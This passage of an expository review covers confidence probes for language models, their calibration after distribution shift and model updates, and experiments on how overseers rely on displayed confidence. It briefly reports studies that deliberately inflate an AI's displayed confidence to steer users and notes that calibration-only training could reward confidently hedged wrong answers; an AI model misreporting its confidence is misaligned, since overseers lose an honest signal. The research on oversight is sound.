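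This protection makes the probe underconfident on easy questions. On a set of school science questions, dropout worsened the Brier score in 5 of 6 combinations. Phi-4 got 97.9% of these questions right, but the dropout probe applied after the answer had an ECE of 0.181, so its average confidence was at most 84%. An overseer who checks every answer below 95% confidence would check many answers unnecessarily. Unlearning takes more computation but matched or beat the ordinary probe in 5 of the 6 combinations, so it may be the better choice where hard questions are rare.

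### Statistical guarantees after a shift

Zollo and colleagues prove that their method's calibration error for agreement shrinks towards zero as the number of unmarked questions grows. The guarantee doesn't cover correctness, and it assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the old ones. The bound is also loose, shrinking roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/6}$ for $n$ questions, so halving it takes at least 64 times as many questions.

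They then deliberately broke the assumption by calibrating on one question set and testing on another. The learned probe's average ECE rose from 0.046 to 0.095 in mathematics and from 0.119 to 0.157 on factual questions. For a simpler version of the method, which only rescales token probabilities, ECE rose more in mathematics, from 0.045 to 0.140. The uncorrected token probabilities would have given 0.101, so the correction fitted on the first question set made them worse.

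In robot experiments, Podolinsky and colleagues tested a probe that raises an alarm when it predicts that a robot will fail. A false alarm corresponds to an overseer checking a right answer, and a missed failure to accepting a wrong one. The method looks for an alarm threshold that, with 90% confidence, keeps false alarms within a set limit and detects a minimum share of failures in time. As a safeguard, it returns no threshold if the calibration data can't support one.

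In 14 runs on simulated tasks, the certified method abstained every time at a false-alarm limit of 10%, and in 4 to 7 runs at limits between 15% and 50%. At a limit of 20%, the table compares it with a standard conformal method that controls only false alarms and always returned a threshold. The certified method also had to detect at least 35% of failures in time.

| | Certified method | Standard conformal method |
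|---|---|---|
| Runs with a threshold | 7 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Runs within the false-alarm limit, familiar tasks | 100% | 57% |
| Runs within the false-alarm limit, unseen tasks | 71% | 21% |
| Average false-alarm rate, familiar tasks | 10.4% | 19.2% |
| Average false-alarm rate, unseen tasks | 15.5% | 37.2% |
| Failures detected in time, familiar tasks | 58.1% | 72.9% |
| Failures detected in time, unseen tasks | 37.0% | 61.8% |

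The certified method's figures cover only the runs in which it returned a threshold, which favours it. It also held up better on unseen tasks because it is more conservative. Its false-alarm rate on familiar tasks was about half the limit, which left room for an increase on unseen ones, but it detected fewer failures. It met the target for timely detection in only 57% of its certified runs on unseen tasks.

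When the method abstains, either the calibration data are too few or the probe is too weak. But it decides whether to abstain using only familiar tasks, so it can't detect that the next tasks will be different. As a result, it certified some thresholds that later broke their limits on unseen tasks.

Certification may also need more data than a small project has. On a real robot, each run had only 12 to 14 successful attempts for calibration, too few to certify any useful pair of targets in most runs. Even with no false alarms in 13 successful attempts, one could be 90% confident only that the false-alarm rate was below 16%.

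### Teaching the model to state the probe's confidence

Customers of closed models can't read hidden states, so Xi and colleagues used a probe to train the model's stated confidence. They sampled 20 responses to each trivia question, scored them with the probe, and replaced the confidence stated in each response with the probe's score. One response wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture, with a stated confidence of 85%. They changed this to 66%, both in the reasoning and after the answer. They used another language model to remove responses whose wording no longer fitted the number, then fine-tuned the base version of the original model, which lacks its later training, on 10,000 of the edited responses.

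Training lowered the average ECE of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on three unfamiliar factual question sets from 0.542 to 0.113 and raised the AUROC from 0.715 to 0.783. A variant that gave every response to a question the same average score reached an ECE of 0.099. The original probe's ECE on these sets averaged about 0.056, so training transferred most, but not all, of the improvement. On a hard multiple-choice set, the trained model had a lower ECE than the probe (0.058 compared with 0.089).

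Labels based on the model's actual success rate on each question were more accurate than the probe's scores, but models trained on those labels had an ECE of 0.227. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they depend only on information already in the hidden state. The success rate also reflects variation that the hidden state doesn't contain, which a model can only memorise one question at a time.

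The probe's weaknesses carry over to the new stated confidence. When the model chose the same wrong option regardless of how the researchers ordered the choices, the probe's confidence averaged 0.67, and the trained model's stated confidence was also high.

Developers can also train stated confidence directly on outcomes, as the earlier method ConfTuner does. On the unfamiliar factual sets, ConfTuner had a slightly higher ECE (0.125) than the model trained on probe scores, but a better AUROC (0.815) and a better Brier score. However, it trains only the final confidence number. When its responses also gave a confidence during the reasoning, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on probe scores.

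*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence twice. The first number, given before the reasoning, is trained to match the share of sampled answers to that question that are right. The second, given after the answer, is trained to match whether that answer is right. On mathematics, this reduced the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5% compared with the best single-number method. The training also rewards right answers, because a model rewarded only for calibration could do well by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

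When a model is trained to state the probe's score as its own confidence, the overseer loses an independent estimate. With a separate probe, the gap between 85% and 66% in the York example is a reason to check the answer, but training removes that gap. The stated number is generated text, so a different prompt or later training could change it. If it drifts, an overseer can rescale the number outside the model, but correcting the model itself takes another round of fine-tuning. A signal that developers use as a training target may also stop measuring what it measured before.

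### Model updates and deployed probes

The evidence on whether a probe still works after its model changes is mostly indirect. In the artificial-uncertainty experiments, researchers fitted probes on an altered model and used them successfully on the original, so a probe can still work after some changes to a model's weights. But they chose alterations that kept the two versions similar, and a new release may differ much more.

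Even a change in a model's settings can change which probe works best. When Xi and colleagues made their models choose words more randomly, the best probe for Qwen3-14B kept its configuration, but the best one for Ministral-3-8B moved from layer 20 to layer 24 and read a different part of the computation. They chose the probe configuration separately for each model, and a developer should expect to choose it again after an update.

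Probing a separate model that reads the answer, as Gros and Devanbu did for GPT-4o, avoids part of the problem, because updating GPT-4o doesn't change how the small model represents code. An update can still change which mistakes GPT-4o makes, so the probe's confidences would still need checking. On familiar kinds of code, the probe had an AUROC of 0.76 and a skill of 0.17 before rescaling, so this arrangement can work reasonably well without access to the main model.

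Refitting a probe takes little compute once a developer has labelled data from the new version. The robot probe of Podolinsky and colleagues trains in 6.8 seconds on one graphics card. Another AI model labelled the robot videos for about one cent per failed attempt, and under $50 in total. If experts had to do the labelling, it would account for most of the expense of keeping a confidence probe current.

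Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the best-known probes in a commercial product, which detect attempts to misuse the model rather than estimate confidence. Existing designs did not transfer well from short inputs to long ones. New designs handled the longer inputs, but handling a wide range of changes also required varied training data. A confidence probe that averages hidden states could have similar trouble, because a mistake in one place contributes less to the average in a longer text.

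No company has published a long-run monitoring record for a confidence probe in use. By contrast, Davis and colleagues tested their kidney models on nine years of hospital admissions, and weather services post monthly scores. The experiments test a probe once on each new set of questions, so they can't show how quickly its calibration fades in daily use, how often the probe needs refitting, or whether a drift alarm would give enough warning.

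## Studies of people who are shown confidence estimates

A calibrated probe helps only if the overseer uses its confidence estimate to make a good decision. Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers that a check would have caught, and under-reliance means checking or rejecting correct ones. Researchers measure both by giving people a task, showing them an AI system's answer with some indication of its confidence, and recording what they decide.

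The main experiments took their confidence estimates from token probabilities, ordinary classifiers, averaged human answers or a script, and none used a probe. This probably makes little difference to how people react, since they see only a number or a phrase. But the experiments didn't test how people would cope with a probe's typical failures, such as high scores for errors that the model makes consistently.

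### What readers infer from wording

Most users of a language model see no confidence figure and judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge answers this way. They showed each of 301 people 40 of a model's answers, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

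The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates were only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of about 0.6, and were usually too high on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of this overestimate. The researchers picked questions to cover each model's whole range of confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right, and readers used to a more reliable model would expect better.

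In further experiments, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" and came in three lengths. Readers were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, even though the extra text didn't help them recognise errors. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations (median 115 words for GPT-3.5) and 0.57 for versions of about nine words that gave only the answer and the degree of certainty.

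Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the judgements in which the two agreed, such as "I am not sure" on a low-confidence answer. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and ranked the answers more accurately. But no participant worked with a model whose wording was consistently trustworthy, so the experiment can't show how much people would learn to rely on one.

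Matched wording helped participants judge the model better, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They usually agreed with the model. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but had nothing better to replace it with. An overseer who can run a test or consult a source is much better placed to correct one.

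### Adding a number

An older experiment with an ordinary classifier showed the same limit. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After making a prediction, some participants saw a well-calibrated estimate of how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

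Showing people the model's confidence changed their reliance in the right direction. People who saw it chose the model's prediction much more often when confidence exceeded 80%, while those who didn't chose the prediction about equally often at every confidence level. This also happened when people had to decide whether to delegate to the model without seeing its prediction, which is close to accepting an answer unread.

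The participants' final accuracy, however, did not improve. The model was right on 75% of the cases and people working alone on 65%, and it was more accurate than they were at every level of confidence. Overruling even its doubtful predictions would therefore have lowered accuracy on average. Because human judgement had so little to add, the result reflects the task more than the effect of displaying confidence. The study also had only nine participants in each combination of conditions.

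People often fail to follow a system that is more accurate than they are. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that the AI had historically been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answer raised participants' accuracy, but only to 49.8%. Adding an explanation made them more confident without making them more accurate. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42%. Judging from the test statistics, only about 27 people took part, so the exact figures are uncertain.

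### Recognising a miscalibrated system

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when an AI's displayed confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In each of two experiments, 126 people identified American cities from photographs, saw an AI's suggestion and confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for every group, but its average displayed confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third.

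Everyone worked through ten practice photos and then 30 more. In the first experiment, people never learned which answers were right. In the second, the researchers told them in advance whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice.

| Average AI confidence | Warning and feedback | Noticed the miscalibration | Adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy (points) |
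|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29% | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% | No | – | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% | No | 26% | 70% | 7.2 |
| 60% | Yes | 76% | 45% | 7.0 |
| 70% | Yes | – | 59% | 12.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 74% | 46% | 8.0 |

People could improve on the AI's accuracy in this task. On average, people working alone identified 65% of these photos correctly, so a gain of 12 points would take them to about 77%, above the AI's 70%. Displaying confidence that was ten percentage points too high or too low removed around 40% of that gain. People accepted more wrong advice when the AI was overconfident and rejected more correct advice when it was underconfident.

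Few people noticed the problem without help, and they had little chance to. Even with feedback, ten answers would have been too few, because an AI that is right 80% of the time will get seven or fewer right in about a third of ten-answer sets. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% with reasonable certainty takes more than a hundred marked answers.

The warnings raised the share of participants who recognized the AI's miscalibration to about three quarters, but the researchers had told them the answer. The warnings did not significantly improve results. People told that the AI was overconfident accepted less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice. They came to distrust its predictions as well as its confidence, although its accuracy hadn't changed. The wording may have contributed, since its example described an AI that claimed 90% confidence and was right 70%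 of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A more precise message, such as "read 80% as 70%", might have worked better. It would be simpler to correct the number before showing it to anyone.

Li and colleagues kept the miscalibration constant, and none of the other experiments made calibration fail partway through. These studies therefore don't show whether people would notice if a probe worked for months and then failed after a model update. People in that position seem unlikely to notice more reliably than people whose AI was miscalibrated from the start, because a good record gives them a reason to stop checking. Random checks of accepted answers are a more dependable way to detect such a failure than an overseer's impression.

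### What the overseer knows and the probe doesn't

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that a perfectly calibrated confidence estimate can lead a sensible person to the wrong decision. Calibration holds on average over all cases with the same displayed confidence, but the person also has information that the system lacks, and that information can interact with the displayed confidence.

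Suppose a probe assigns a confidence of 0.80 to 1,000 answers in the overseer's own field and 0.90 to 1,000 answers in a field the overseer barely knows. The overseer finds half of each group plausible and half doubtful. These impressions are very informative in the familiar field but nearly useless in the other.

| Probe's confidence | Overseer's impression | Share right | Best decision at a 95% threshold |
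|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Plausible | 98% | Accept |
| 0.80 | Doubtful | 62% | Check |
| 0.90 | Plausible | 93% | Check |
| 0.90 | Doubtful | 87% | Check |

The probe is calibrated, since 80% of the answers it marks 0.80 are right, as are 90% of those it marks 0.90. The overseer's impressions are also sound overall, because plausible answers are right more often than doubtful ones. Yet the best policy is to accept plausible answers marked 0.80 and check plausible answers marked 0.90. Anyone who assumes that higher confidence deserves more trust will never find this policy.

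If a check takes ten minutes and a repair takes 200, checking all 2,000 answers takes 20,000 minutes. An overseer with this assumption can do no better than accept every plausible answer, which takes 19,000 minutes. The best policy overall takes 17,000 minutes.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that infinitely many such cases exist, even when the displayed confidence is the exact probability given all the information available to the system. The proof doesn't show that such cases are common. An overseer could also avoid the problem by learning how the two fields differ, but that takes feedback, which overseers often lack.

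Their remedy is to make the displayed confidence agree in direction with the person's own. If $b$ is the displayed confidence and $h$ the person's confidence beforehand, the two are aligned when

$$P(\text{right}\mid b,h)\le P(\text{right}\mid b',h')\quad\text{whenever } b\le b'\text{ and } h\le h'.$$

Someone who trusts higher numbers more can then reach the best policy. Multicalibration can achieve alignment, with the person's confidence levels as the groups. In the example, the system would first ask for the overseer's impression and then display 0.98, 0.62, 0.93 or 0.87, and the ordinary threshold would work.

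In data from 471 people across four earlier tasks, people who saw the AI's confidence outperformed the AI alone only in the task with the best alignment. Because comparing four different tasks is weak evidence, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment with 703 people. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn at random would be red or black, and could revise the guess after seeing the AI's confidence. In three groups, that confidence was perfectly calibrated, and the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw.

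When their first guess was not the best one, people in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. But these groups also saw different cards, which could themselves have affected people's choices. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because it saw the same kind of cards as the worst-aligned group, with only the displayed confidence changed. Realigning that confidence using data from 302 other players raised the share of best final guesses by about two percentage points. The evidence for this gain was weak among players whose first guess was wrong.

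Alignment also requires the overseer to form an impression of each answer by reading it, and avoiding that reading was much of the reason for having a probe. It is therefore more useful for deciding which answers deserve a full check after a quick look than for accepting answers unread. It also adds another source of drift, since an overseer's judgement may improve with practice or a new overseer may take over. These experiments mostly recruited laypeople for tasks that need no training, whereas expert reviewers would have much more knowledge to combine with the confidence estimate.

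### Deliberately exaggerated confidence

If people underuse good advice, a developer could exaggerate its confidence to encourage them to follow it. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on tasks that included dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing incomes. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, and its original confidence was roughly calibrated.

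They rescaled the confidence in whichever answer the advice favoured, using the formula for logistic recalibration. But they chose the slope and intercept to make people's final answers as accurate as possible, according to a model of how earlier participants had responded to advice. For example, setting the slope and intercept to 1 would turn 0.55 into 0.77 and 0.90 into 0.96. With those settings, no displayed value could fall below 0.73, so people would never see that the advice was close to a guess.

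Fifty Americans per task saw either the original or the exaggerated confidence, assigned at random. Exaggeration raised accuracy in nearly all the tasks. Among new British participants, 50 per task, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on the paintings task and 1.7 on the cities task.

This appears to contradict the city experiment by Li and colleagues, in which overconfidence reduced the benefit of the AI. The results probably differ because the advice was not equally better than people's own judgment in the two experiments. For paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and unaided people were right 64% of the time, so almost anything that made people follow the advice would help. Li and colleagues' AI was only about five points better than people alone, and following it more often meant giving up many of their own correct answers.

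The benefit of exaggeration therefore depends on the advice being more accurate than the people receiving it, and a distribution shift can remove that advantage. If the advice became less accurate than they are, the same formula would push them towards worse answers and hide the low confidence that might have warned them. Even without a shift, exaggeration could hurt an overseer who accepts answers above a 95% confidence threshold. Answers with a true confidence of 0.90 would appear as 0.96, so the overseer would skip a ten-minute check on each one and spend an average of 20 minutes on repairs.

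Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users, and they don't recommend it for practical use. They also treated people's behaviour as fixed, but people might learn to discount inflated numbers. The distrust that Li and colleagues observed suggests that people who discover the inflation could also reject good advice. A developer who wants people to accept more answers can encourage this honestly by displaying the calibrated probability beside a recommendation to accept or check the answer.

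Overly cautious confidence estimates can also be useful, though for a different purpose. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that pictured blood cells were of a type associated with cancer. They practised with feedback, then with an AI that was right 94% of the time, and finally worked alone. While working with the AI, one group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another group saw well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the AI's verdicts.

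Only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error, measured by the Brier score's reliability term, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The novices had been far too certain, and the cautious display led them to give more moderate estimates. They didn't learn which cells were hard to judge, and their accuracy improved no more than the other groups' did. The experiment took a single session, so the effect may not last.

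An overseer might pick up a general level of certainty from a probe in the same way. A highly accurate model with a calibrated probe produces many scores near 1, and seeing them constantly could leave the overseer overconfident in their own judgement on the answers they do check. The paper recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and clearly labelling any version altered for teaching. It does not treat its result as permission to misreport confidence in secret.

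### Trust after an error

Weather forecasts offer better evidence on how people respond to errors, because users soon learn what happened. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, found that people made better decisions when forecasts included uncertainty, and that forecast errors did less harm. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, reports the same advantage for non-experts in a series of simulated decisions, although the best way to express the uncertainty varied.

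In one such simulation, participants managed road salting. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) gives the costs as $1,000 for each day of salting and a $5,000 penalty for leaving the roads unsalted when they froze, so salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing exceeds 20%. If the forecast gives only a low of 34°F and the temperature falls to 31°F, the forecast was wrong and the manager pays the penalty. Adding a 30% chance of freezing to the same forecast would have led the manager to salt, and the freeze would be no reason to distrust the forecast.

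A probe's confidence estimate can protect trust in the same way. One error among answers marked 0.97 is not evidence that the probe has failed, since about three in every hundred should be wrong. But an overseer could use the same argument to dismiss the errors of a probe that has failed, so the overseer needs to count them. If eight of 100 checked answers were wrong, the overseer should suspect the probe, because a calibrated one would produce eight or more errors only about 1% of the time.

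Personal experience is a poor guide to small risks. LeClerc cites research in which people judged rare events less likely after experiencing a series of outcomes than after reading the probability. If 3% of answers are wrong, an overseer who checks 20 has a 54% chance of finding no errors, and may then conclude that checking is pointless.

False alarms can have a similar effect. If the threshold for checking is 0.95, answers marked 0.90 are worth checking, but nine out of ten of those checks will find nothing wrong. If the software displays only "check this", the overseer may start to ignore it, as people do with weather warnings after repeated false alarms. Showing the 0.90 at least lets the overseer know to expect false alarms.
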